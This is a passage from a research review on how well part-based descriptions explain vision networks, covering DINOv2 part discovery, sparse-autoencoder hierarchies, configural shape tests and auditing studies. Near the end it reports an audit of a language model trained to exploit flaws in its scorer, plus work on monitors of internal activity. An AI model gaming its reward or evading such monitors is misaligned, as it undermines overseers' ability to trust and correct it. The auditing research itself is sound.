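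Later networks contain much more information about parts. DINOv2, the transformer that DisParQ builds on, learned to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image. In pictures of birds, its features for patches on one wing resemble those for patches on other wings, and the same is true of eyes. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this similarity to find parts without further training. Its method divides the object into regions wherever the brightness changes sharply, averages DINOv2's features within each region and clusters the averages.

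The score for a set of clusters is how much information a cluster gives about the annotated part, from 0 for none to 100 for a perfect match. With 16 clusters on CUB, clustering the features of regions scored 65.5, clustering the features of individual patches scored 56.9, and the best method with its own training scored 79.0. The gap between regions and patches was much larger on photographs of faces, where regions scored 41.0 and patches 2.0. Both regions and patches used DINOv2's features, so the low score for patches can't mean that the features contain no information about the parts of a face. How much part structure an auditor finds in the same features therefore depends on the clustering method.

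The boundaries between parts were less clear. Rawlekar and colleagues found that 21.9% of 26,459 patches on objects contained more than one part. Patches closer to a boundary had features that belonged less clearly to a single part, although the correlation was moderate (0.36 to 0.38 in absolute value, depending on the measure).

Other researchers have used the same features. *One-shot In-context Part Segmentation* (2025) describes a system that marks the parts of an object in a new picture from one labelled example. It compares the two pictures using features from DINOv2 and from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The latter supply information about the object's overall structure. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces DINOv2's successor and tests the new network's patch features with simple classifiers and by matching points between images.

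These results show that parts can be decoded from a network's features, but not that the network uses them, or that the features at a part contain information only about that part. When Aniraj and colleagues tested DINOv3 on birds, features from the part an attribute belongs to predicted that attribute barely better than features from other parts. A cluster can therefore mark heads accurately while its features also carry information about wings.

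*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to test how features in DINOv2 are used, with a sparse autoencoder and a program that labels every region of a picture. Turning down an entry that fired for paintings removed a painting from the labelled picture and left the rest almost unchanged. Turning down an entry for cars also removed a van. When an entry for beds was turned down, the program labelled the pillows "pillow" and the bedspread "table", so the features evidently still contained enough information to identify the pillows. These are individual examples, and the entries stand for whole objects, so they show how entries for parts could be tested but do not test them.

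### Hierarchies in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of entries with no stated relations between them. Several researchers have tried to arrange these entries in a hierarchy, which might seem to be what a part ontology needs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, June 2026) compared six types of autoencoder trained on three vision encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2.

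For most types, they inferred the hierarchy from which entries were active together. If one entry was nearly always active when another was, they made the first the parent and the second its child. They then checked whether the result made sense, for example whether each child was more specific than its parent and whether children of the same parent resembled one another.

A plain autoencoder, not trained to learn a hierarchy, did fairly well on these two checks. On CLIP, the hierarchy covered about a third of the autoencoder's entries, but parent and child entries were often active to inconsistent degrees. One cause is absorption, in which a specific entry is active in place of a general one, so that the entry for "dog" is inactive when the entry for "corgi" is active. Grandien and colleagues also describe a milder form, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child grows stronger.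 An autoencoder trained to reconstruct the activity at several levels of sparsity produced a deeper hierarchy, which covered about half of its entries.

The worst results came from H-SAE, an architecture with the hierarchy built in. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, designed it for language models. It has a set of general entries, each with its own small autoencoder for more specific ones. The small autoencoder runs only when its general entry is active, so "corgi" can never be active without "dog", and the two add up:

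corgi = dog + (what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs)

On Gemma 2, a language model, Muchane and colleagues found that building a hierarchy into the tool improved reconstruction and kept the entries at least as easy to interpret. On vision encoders, Grandien and colleagues found that parents and children were active together, as the design requires, but children were almost never more specific than their parents, and the images that activated an entry were hardly more alike than random images. The two studies used different data and measures, so the later one doesn't refute the earlier, but it does show that an auditor can't trust a hierarchy just because someone built it into the tool.

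#### Matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed how the autoencoder chooses its entries. An ordinary one scores them all at once. Theirs uses matching pursuit, which picks the entry whose direction d best fits the activity r, subtracts that entry's contribution and repeats the process on what is left:

new r = r − (d · r)d, where d has length 1.

Suppose "dog" is the direction (1, 0), the detail that makes a dog a corgi is (0, 1), and the activity is (3, 1). The method first picks "dog" with a strength of 3, which leaves (0, 1), and then picks the corgi detail with a strength of 1. Each step removes the part of the activity that the last entry accounted for, so a specific entry is less likely to repeat the general one.

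The researchers tested this on artificial data with a known hierarchy of 20 concepts, in which three of the 11 top-level concepts had three children each. Two standard autoencoders merged the children with their parents, and a third, designed for hierarchies, kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. Only matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the sibling relations, and it too failed when the siblings were very similar. On DINOv2, CLIP and two other vision models, it also reconstructed the activity more accurately than the other autoencoders when all used the same number of active entries.

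Yet when Grandien and colleagues looked for a hierarchy in a matching-pursuit autoencoder trained on CLIP, they found none. Their method relies on entries being active together, which the autoencoder's training discourages for similar entries. When they linked entries by similarity of direction instead, they found a hierarchy, but again the children were almost never more specific than their parents. Success on the artificial data has thus not carried over to a hierarchy that people would recognise in real images.

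#### Kind-of, not part-of

Even a successful hierarchy of this type would not be an ontology of parts. Muchane and colleagues model only relations between a category and its kinds, such as dog and corgi. Costa and colleagues' artificial concepts are parents and children in the same abstract sense. Grandien and colleagues study relations between the general and the specific, defined loosely enough to place a tennis racket under tennis, and mention part-whole hierarchies as another type. In one of their hierarchies, eggs appear beside hens and roosters under "chicken", although an egg is neither a kind of chicken nor a part of one.

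Inferring relations from joint activity can't separate the two types, as some invented figures show:

| Active entry | Possible parent | How often the parent is also active | Actual relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Bird | 100% | Kind-of |
| Beak | Bird | 98% | Part-of |
| Wheel | Car | 60% | Part-of |

With a cut-off of 90%, "sparrow" and "beak" would appear side by side under "bird", as if a beak were a kind of bird. "Wheel" would not appear under "car", because bicycles and prams have wheels too.

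An auditor could separate part-of from kind-of by also comparing where the entries are active. The region for "sparrow" should cover about the same area as the one for "bird", while the region for "beak" should cover a much smaller area inside the "bird" region. This comparison requires an autoencoder trained on the features of individual patches. The autoencoders that Grandien and colleagues trained on CLIP and DINOv2 received a single vector for each image, which doesn't record where anything is.

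## Whether networks use how parts are arranged

A network could have one unit for wheels and another for car doors without representing whether the wheels are under the doors or on the roof. A list of parts would describe that network quite well, but it would badly misdescribe a network that relies on relations between parts, as Biederman thinks people do with geons. Recent networks differ a great deal in how much they rely on these relations, so how much an auditor loses by leaving them out depends on the network.

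### Texture and local shape

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained on photographs predicted people's judgements of shape on several sets of images and were sensitive to nonaccidental properties, such as whether an edge is straight or curved. This suggested that networks might process shape much as people do. But a network can detect whether an edge is straight or curved from a small part of the image, so it could detect every curve in a bear's outline without combining them into the shape of a bear.

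In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tried to separate local from overall shape. They first gave VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, 40 silhouettes filled with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with a golf ball's dimples. The network's top answer matched the shape for five pictures, the surface for four, and neither for the rest. Its top answer was also wrong for all 20 glass figurines and all 40 outline drawings, although people name both easily.

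These failures don't prove that VGG-19 had no information about shape, because misleading surfaces might have outweighed it. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem. Black silhouettes remove most of the competing evidence, and the network's top five answers included the right name for 20 of 40 objects shown this way. The number fell to seven for white silhouettes and nine for red ones.

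To find out what VGG-19 had picked up from the black silhouettes, the researchers made two altered versions of six that it had classified correctly. In one, they rearranged the parts, which kept most of the local edges but destroyed the overall shape. In the other, they kept the overall shape but made the outline jagged. A different group of ten people saw each version, for one second per picture.

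| Silhouettes | VGG-19: right name in top five | People: right name |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 28% |
| Edges jagged | 0 of 6 | 92% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between people and VGG-19. It used only six pictures, and people could write down whatever they saw, while VGG-19 was limited to 1,000 labels and allowed five guesses. The network could not describe the scrambled violin as pieces of a broken guitar, as one person did. Rearranging the parts also affected the network somewhat. On average, it assigned the correct label 2.26 times as much probability when the silhouette was intact as when the parts were rearranged.

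In 2022 Baker and James Elder ran a similar test on animal silhouettes. They cut each one across the middle, flipped the bottom half from left to right and joined the halves again. Elder told York University that these "Frankensteins" have "all the right local features, but in the wrong places". People did much worse with the Frankensteins than with whole animals, while the networks did about equally well with both, according to *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks. Changes meant to make the networks more brain-like didn't bring their results closer to people's.

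*Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) reports a similar result for photographs. Each test used one original image and two versions in which an algorithm had disrupted the object's structure. People were right more than 85% of the time, more often than any model that hadn't been specially trained for the task.

Other networks reach respectable accuracy without using arrangement. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built BagNets, whose units each receive information from only a small square of the image. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) report in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that a BagNet names the right ImageNet class 61.3% of the time with squares of 33 by 33 pixels, and 41.4% of the time with squares of 9 by 9. Other networks may work differently, but an auditor can't take a good ImageNet score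 as evidence that a network uses the arrangement of parts.

Some evidence points the other way. Adding the same dot to two simple patterns can make them easier for people to tell apart, for instance because the dots line up in one pattern but not the other. *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that most of the networks it tested showed the same advantage. Vision transformers were less like people, and three of the four networks trained without labels showed a disadvantage instead. These two types of network did best on a harder test with pictures of animals.

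### One set of pieces, two animals

Doshi and colleagues thought the Frankenstein test had weaknesses. The flip doesn't change a symmetrical shape, such as a turtle seen from above, and plain black shapes can hide subtler differences. They wanted pictures with normal surfaces where local evidence still wouldn't help, so they made each pair of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

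To make a pair, the researchers started with random noise and used an image generator to remove it in small steps, guided by a description. At every step, they computed one set of changes to make the current picture more like a wolf and another to make the rearranged picture more like an elephant. They put the second set back into the original order and added it to the first. By the end, the pieces suited both animals. The test has 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal.

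The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which a model f names both animals:

CSS = (1/N) × Σ [f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ′]

Here N is the number of pairs, xᵢ and xᵢ′ are the two pictures in a pair, and yᵢ and yᵢ′ are the animals they show. The bracket is 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. A model that guessed at random would get both right in 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 of the pairs, or 1.2%.

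The score requires correct answers for both pictures in a pair because a model that ignored the order of the pieces would give both the same answer. That model could get half the pictures right by naming one of the two animals in every pair, but its CSS would be zero.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models, including these four:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | CSS | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
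| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 61.28% | 5.5% | 4 of 72 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled images | 76.35% | 23.61% | 17 of 72 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images and text | 74.96% | 77.78% | 56 of 72 |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% | 44 of 72 |

ViT-B/16 and SigLIP are vision transformers with the same basic design and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but their scores differ by 54 points. Of all the models tested, DINOv2 and models trained to match images with text scored highest, and the best came close to the score of people who saw each picture for three quarters of a second.

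Some of SigLIP's lead may come from training on more paintings. The generator was instructed to produce paintings, and a training set of captioned web images probably contains more of them than a set of labelled photographs. A model that can't recognise a painted wolf fails the test whether or not it uses arrangement.

In a second analysis, which didn't depend on naming the animals, the researchers compared how similar a network's activity was for pictures with the same pieces but different animals, and for pictures with the same animal but different pieces. In ResNet-50, which had a CSS of 16.67%, sharing pieces made the activity more similar in every layer, including the last. In EVA-CLIP, another model trained with text, shared pieces mattered in the early layers, the animal began to matter just past the middle, and sharing pieces made no difference by the end. In models with a higher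 CSS, the pieces generally had less influence on the last layer (a correlation of −0.70). This supports the explanation that models with a high CSS use arrangement, although a network unfamiliar with paintings might also have to rely on the pieces.

### Why shape bias is a different measure

Researchers had usually measured the use of shape with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Robert Geirhos and his colleagues introduced this test in 2018. In its simplest form,

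shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People choose the shape about 95% of the time, while ResNet-50 chooses the texture in 70 to 80% of cases.

The ratio measures which kind of evidence a model relies on more, but it is a poor measure of how good that evidence is. Suppose one model gives 60 shape answers and 20 texture answers to 100 pictures, while another gives three shape answers and one texture answer and gets the other 96 wrong. Both have a shape bias of 0.75. A model's shape bias can also rise because it gets worse at recognizing textures.

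Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, found that this happens in practice. They used an earlier measure of arrangement, on which a network scores higher if its activity stays the same when an object moves, turns or changes size, and lower if its activity stays the same when the image is in scrambled pieces. When ResNet-50 was trained on images with altered textures, its shape bias rose from 0.214 to 0.814, but its arrangement score rose only from 0.242 to 0.250. The later study found the same result with the CSS. Even when shape bias was corrected for accuracy, its correlation with the CSS was 0.64 across the 86 models, so each measure accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

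The difference matters for audits because the CSS was better than shape bias at predicting some other properties an auditor would want to know. Its correlation with how far a model relied on the object instead of the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. Its correlation with resistance to noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. An auditor who concluded from a high shape bias that a model attends to whole objects could easily be wrong.

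### Blocking attention between distant patches

In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through attention, so researchers can block attention between distant patches to test whether the network uses them. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. In a chosen layer, they let each patch attend only to patches within one or two steps of it, or only to patches further away. The class token, which summarises the image, could still attend to everything.

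When patches could attend only to their neighbours, the CSS fell sharply, especially in the middle layers, but it hardly changed when they could attend only to distant patches. In the low-scoring ViT-B/16, restricting attention to neighbours lowered the CSS less.

This intervention is evidence about what DINOv2 uses, but the two conditions differ in how many patches they remove as well as in distance. Only 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, counting the patch itself. Restricting attention to neighbours therefore removes about 95% of the patches, while restricting it to distant ones removes about 5%. A fairer comparison would keep only 13 distant patches. The weaker effect in ViT-B/16 suggests that the number of patches removed doesn't fully explain the result, though that network's score also started lower and so had less room to fall.

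To use arrangement, a network must also keep track of where things are. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) separated information about position from information about content. It reports that in high-scoring models the position information stays intact into the deeper layers, while the content at each position changes to reflect its context. An auditor who reads only the content from those layers would miss the position information.

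### Squares and semantic parts

The pieces in these pictures are squares, so a piece might contain half an ear and some grey background. A piece also doesn't belong to the same semantic part in both pictures. It might look like a wolf's ear in one order and a section of an elephant's leg in the other. An auditor who listed the visible parts would therefore write two different lists, and the lists alone might be enough to tell the animals apart.

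A network could therefore score highly by using the arrangement of the pieces but not the arrangement of the parts. It might join neighbouring pieces into a trunk, join others into a pair of tusks, and answer "elephant" without registering where the trunk is in relation to the tusks. The low scores of BagNets make it unlikely that the joins between pieces are enough by themselves, but they don't rule this out. A BagNet's squares are at most 33 pixels wide and each piece is 64, so a trunk that stretches across two pieces is too large for a BagNet even though it is only one part. Doshi and colleagues accept that their test is about whole objects and doesn't directly examine how parts combine.

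They call high scorers' processing holistic, but the evidence shows only that it is configural, which, as with faces, is compatible with separate representations of the parts. A test of whether recent networks use the arrangement of semantic parts would have to move whole parts around, as Baker and colleagues did with their six silhouettes.

### Wholes from a set of lines

Capsule networks were meant to use the arrangement of parts, since each part capsule predicts the position of the whole. In *SynDaCaTE*, Levi and van der Wilk (2025) tested whether the design of Sabour and colleagues works as intended. They generated images of characters made of lines, so they knew the position, size and rotation of every line. This let them split the task into finding the parts in an image and inferring the whole from the parts.

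An ordinary convolutional network needed fewer examples than the capsule network to learn to classify characters directly from images. The researchers then gave both networks information about the lines, taken from another network that had learned to find them. Both improved a great deal and performed about equally well. The capsule network's main weakness was therefore finding the parts, and its special machinery gave it no clear advantage once it had them. This makes its earlier success on digits weak evidence that it had learned how strokes make up a digit.

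A network built on attention did much better at inferring wholes. It received the lines of up to three characters in random order and had to infer which characters they formed and where. With at least two layers of attention, its error was less than a tenth of any other model's. With one layer, it had no such advantage. Doubling the network's width, which roughly quadruples its parameters, made little difference. Attention therefore seems well suited to using relations between parts. But these small networks received the exact parts and were trained for the task, and ViT-B/16's low score shows that a network can have many layers of attention and still make little use of arrangement.

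### Shapes with the same parts

Quadrilaterals are a purer test of relations than animals are. A square and an irregular quadrilateral both have four sides and four corners, so their lists of parts are identical. They differ only in the relations between those parts, such as which sides are parallel, equal in length or at right angles.

*Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with people on 11 quadrilaterals. People looked for the odd one out, and pairs of shapes they easily told apart counted as very different. The researchers measured how much each network's activity differed between the same pairs. They also tried a symbolic model, which describes a shape by listing properties such as right angles and parallel sides.

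The differences in the best networks correlated with the human ones at close to 0.9, compared with 0.68 for the symbolic model. Adding the symbolic model to the differences in DINOv3 did not improve the predictions. The size of the training set mattered most. All the networks trained on ImageNet-1k, the smallest set, did worse than the symbolic model, and all those trained on LAION-2B, the largest, did better. This may be one reason the networks in the 2018 study, which were also trained on ImageNet, seemed so insensitive to overall shape.

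The networks did worse as the shapes became more complex. In a second task, people looked at one of 68 geometric figures and then found it among six. The time they took to choose correlated at 0.54 with how easily DINOv3 would confuse the figure with the alternatives. Adding the length of the shortest program that could draw the figure raised the correlation to 0.71, so the networks seem to not capture some of the structure that people use.

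In the last task, the researchers ranked 24 drawings made of simple shapes, such as a fish made of an ellipse and a triangle, by how close a network's activity for each drawing was to its activity for a photograph. By chance, the drawing of the same thing as the photograph would have an average rank of 12.5. In the best network, its average rank was 2.2. Pajot and colleagues take the human rank to be 1 because people recognise all the drawings immediately.

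The comparison used the layer of each network that matched people best, which slightly overstates how well the networks match people. The results also do not show whether a network uses parallel sides or right angles when it classifies a photograph.

### How much a bare list leaves out

For a network like VGG-19 or ResNet-50, an auditor may lose fairly little by listing parts without the relations between them. The greater danger is that the list names the wrong things, such as "head" where the network responds to a curve or a patch of fur. For SigLIP or DINOv2, a list of local patches leaves out much of what the models use to tell a wolf from an elephant. It is still unknown whether a list of semantic parts has the same problem.

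Whether a network uses the arrangement of parts depends on the task as well as the network. All birds have their heads and wings in much the same arrangement, so position may add little when telling species apart. IsoPartFormer's high accuracy on birds fits this, since its pair scores don't directly encode relative position.

An auditor can estimate the cost for a particular network by moving parts as well as removing them. The scores below are invented:

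| Network | Normal photograph | Head and tail swapped | Head and tail removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 3 |

Both networks lose seven points without the head and tail, so an auditor who only removed parts would describe them the same way. But when the two parts are swapped, A loses one point and B loses six. "It uses the head and the tail" is a reasonable summary of A, but for B the auditor has to add that the head must be at the front. Moving a part also creates unnatural edges, so the auditor should first cut the parts out and paste them back in their original places to measure how much of the loss comes from the cutting.

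Names for relations need the same checks as names for parts. B might respond to the head being in front of the body, to the head's distance from the tail, or only to the join between head and neck, and "in front of" would correctly describe only the first. Pajot and colleagues' symbolic model used relations with familiar names from geometry, but was a worse guide to how people see quadrilaterals than the best networks were.

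## Whether part descriptions help auditors find faults

A part description can be wrong about some of what a network does and still be useful if it helps auditors find faults they would otherwise miss. To help them, it has to depend mainly on the network, be short enough for a person to work with, and look different when the network is wrong.

### One network, two sets of labels

Many methods that describe a network in human terms need a probe dataset, a collection of images in which people have labelled the concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters. They used three methods to explain a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, with two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

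The first method finds a short weighted list of concepts that predicts the network's answers. For "hockey arena", using ADE20k produced grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while using Pascal produced plaything and road. For "cornfield", "dog" was among the top concepts only when using Pascal.

Using the second method, Network Dissection, the researchers labelled 123 units with both collections, and 60 received very different names. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A unit could respond to both concepts, but its overlap with the other collection's concept was usually below 0.04, the threshold for a match.

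The third method, testing with concept activation vectors, represents each concept as a direction in the model's activation space. For the 32 concepts that were common enough in both ADE20k and Pascal, the directions from the two collections had an average cosine of about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet the directions separated images with the concept from images without it quite well. Many directions can apparently detect "ceiling", and the collection determines which one an auditor finds.

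Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is what each collection contains. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. Such a dataset is a sensible choice for describing how a network normally works, but it will also repeat the coincidences in the training data, and those coincidences cause many of the faults an auditor is looking for.

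They also asked whether the concepts in an explanation are easier to learn than the class they explain. A network that recognises bathrooms by finding toilets and showers should be good at finding them. They trained a simple classifier for each concept on a network's features and scored it from 0 to 100, correcting for how common the concept was. The median score was 7.6 for the concepts used to explain scenes and 37.5 for the scenes themselves. On CUB, it was 2.3 for the concepts and 65.9 for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3, and the five concepts that mattered most in its explanation all scored lower: toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6).

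Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a correct explanation can use only concepts that are easy to learn. That seems too strong, because a network could combine several unreliable signs of a bathroom into a fairly reliable prediction. The comparison also favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to predict them, while each concept got only a simple classifier. Still, the gap on CUB is so large that a network is unlikely to compute the listed concepts first and then derive the species from them.

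### How many concepts a person can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also recruited 125 people online to test how well they could use explanations of different lengths. Most participants saw a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts beside each of ten images and marked the concepts they could see in the image. A program turned their marks into scores for four possible scenes, and the highest-scoring scene counted as their prediction of the network's answer. Another group saw example images of each scene instead of concepts. Guessing at random among the four scenes would be right 25% of the time.

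| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts found | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | | 60.0% |

The researchers chose only images for which correct marks would lead to the network's answer, so the errors in the first three rows came from people missing concepts or seeing ones that weren't there. Even with eight concepts, the lists were barely more useful than a few examples, and the examples took less time.

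The paper proposes an upper limit of 32 concepts, based mostly on participants' preferences. Of the participants, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Accuracy was about the same for 8 and 32, and nobody had to mark more than 32, so the study doesn't show at what number accuracy would collapse. By this standard, a person could cope with IsoPartFormer's six parts and 15 pairs, or with the 16 concepts that DisParQ uses for one image, but DisParQ's full set of 1,024 concepts is far above the limit.

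### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Predicting a network's answer is easier than noticing that the answer is wrong. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested people on both tasks in *HIVE*, which ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. They compared two prototype methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with two heat-map methods, BagNet and GradCAM. ProtoTree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no decisions about whether a prototype is present, while GradCAM highlights the regions that matter to an ordinary network. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

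In one task, people saw a single answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was right. The results for birds were:

| Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |

People believed most of the wrong answers whichever explanation they saw. ProtoPNet had the largest difference between the columns, so its explanations contained some information about errors. If a classifier got 800 of 1,000 photographs right and a reviewer accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as people who saw ProtoPNet's explanations, the reviewer would reject about 93 of the 200 wrong answers and 214 of the 800 right ones. Only 30% of the rejected answers would be wrong, compared with 20% if the reviewer rejected answers at random.

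In another task, people saw four possible answers, each with its explanation, and chose the one they thought was right. Explanations built from prototypical parts were less useful for this task than heat maps. People chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypical parts and 33.8% with ProtoTree's, compared with 71.2% with GradCAM's heat maps, which colour regions of the photograph.

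These figures come from photographs that the models had classified correctly. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell to 26.4% with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues did not test the prototype methods on misclassified photographs, although that test matters most to someone looking for faults.

One reason for the difficulty may be that the models' similarity scores don't match people's judgments of what looks alike. ProtoTree's scores correlated at only 0.06 with people's ratings of the same pairs, and ProtoPNet's showed no reliable relation either.

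*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE's participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities without seeing the scores that the models use to decide. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because pilot participants found them overwhelming. People can't follow how a model adds up its scores without seeing them, so the objection is fair on that point. But the scores might not have helped people spot mistakes, because when ProtoPNet is wrong, its scores favour the wrong species. DisParQ's more recent user study doesn't settle the matter, because participants judged where a model would find a concept, not whether the model was right.

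Participants nevertheless valued the explanations. They would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for a low-risk task and 10.9 points for a high-risk task such as driving. A buyer might therefore accept a less accurate model in exchange for explanations that do little to reveal its errors.

### Birds with removable parts

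It is hard to check an explanation of a network's answer on ordinary photographs, because nobody knows how much a part such as a bird's beak mattered to that answer. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoided this problem in *FunnyBirds* by drawing their own birds. Each of their 50 invented species has a different combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and a program can redraw the same scene without one of these parts. They measured a part's importance by how far the network's score for the correct species fell when the part was missing. The training images included birds with missing parts, so such images were not new to the networks.

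The researchers tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The methods were fairly good at finding the areas that mattered, but all of them were weak at ranking the parts by importance. Of 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet matched with prototypes, only 510 touched the same part as the prototype. Of all the patches, 26.3% touched none of the five listed bird parts, and 18.5% touched four or five of them. An auditor who named one part for each match would often have been wrong.

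The importance scores also have limits. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are species, so a few parts are often enough to identify a bird, and removing a redundant one may change nothing. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they measure importance as if the network handled each part separately.

The backgrounds are also random, so learning them doesn't improve a network's performance. When the researchers tried more realistic backgrounds, the networks learned to ignore them. An explanation method could therefore do well on these birds and still fail to show when a network relies on the background.

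### The water behind the duck

Suppose a classifier has to tell ducks from grouse. In its training photographs, 95% of the ducks are on water and 95% of the grouse are on dry land. It learns to give one point for a duck's bill, one for a duck's tail and three for water, and it answers "duck" if the total is at least 2.5.

| Photograph | Bill | Tail | Water | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
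| Duck on a lake | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Duck |
| Duck on grass | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Grouse (wrong) |
| Grouse beside a lake | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Duck (wrong) |
| Grouse on grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grouse |

The classifier is right on 95% of new photographs from the same source. An auditor with a list of five parts (bill, eyes, wings, feet and tail) removes each in turn from the duck on the lake. Removing the bill lowers the score by one point, as does removing the tail, and removing any other part has no effect. The auditor reports that the bill and tail each account for half of the effect.

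This report correctly lists the bill and the tail as parts the network uses, and the evidence credited to them comes from them. But it leaves out the water, so a reader would expect the classifier to recognise a duck in a field. In a real network, leakage could make the report more misleading by crediting some of the water's points to the bill.

The auditor can find the gap by covering all five parts at once. The total falls only to 3, so the classifier still answers "duck". Hesse and colleagues use a similar test, in which removing everything an explanation marks as important should change the answer. The test shows that something outside the list is enough to produce the answer, but not what it is. A person could look at what remains, suspect the water, and try a duck on grass. The missing concept has an ordinary name that the auditor hadn't thought to include.

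A part list works better when the fault involves a part. A hypothetical classifier learned to recognise mallards mostly from photographs of males, which have glossy green heads. It gives four points for a green head and one for the blue patch on the wing, and it answers "mallard" at 2.5 points or more. Removing the head from a picture of a male lowers the total from 5 to 1, so the auditor reports that the head accounts for most of the score. Anyone who knows that female mallards have brown heads can then see that the classifier will miss them, because a female with the blue patch showing gets only one point.

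In this case, the part name linked the measurement to what people know about ducks, and that suggested which photographs to try. It didn't show which feature of the head the network relied on. If the network had relied on the shape of the bill, the part name would still have been "head", but the females would have caused no trouble. A heat map centred on the head might have led a birdwatcher to the same test, so the example isn't evidence that part names work better than heat maps.

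### Turning activity into ordinary text

Researchers who study language models have begun to describe activity in sentences instead of choosing from a list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to inspect. The first copy receives a vector of activity, h, and writes a short text about it. The second receives only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt vector, ĥ, as close as possible to the original. The researchers measure success as

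share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average vector. A text that conveyed nothing about the particular activity would score 0, and one that allowed perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The method helped to explain why early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, long before the model began answering in Russian, the texts described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to suspect a mistake in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. An auditor with a fixed list of concepts would probably not have included one for a user writing in English whose first language is really Russian.

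In a more controlled test, AI agents audited a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model had learned, for instance, to add chocolate to recipes because this supposedly raised its score. Agents that could read the texts sometimes discovered the underlying motive without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, and had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the scoring system. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts the success rate with the texts at 12 to 15%, four to five times that of the alternatives, so most audits still failed. The texts also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the agents found.

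Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deploying them. In December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain networks fully to work that could help with safety within 18 months. One aim is to improve monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey considers this urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's output may miss more of what it is doing.

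### What free text can hide

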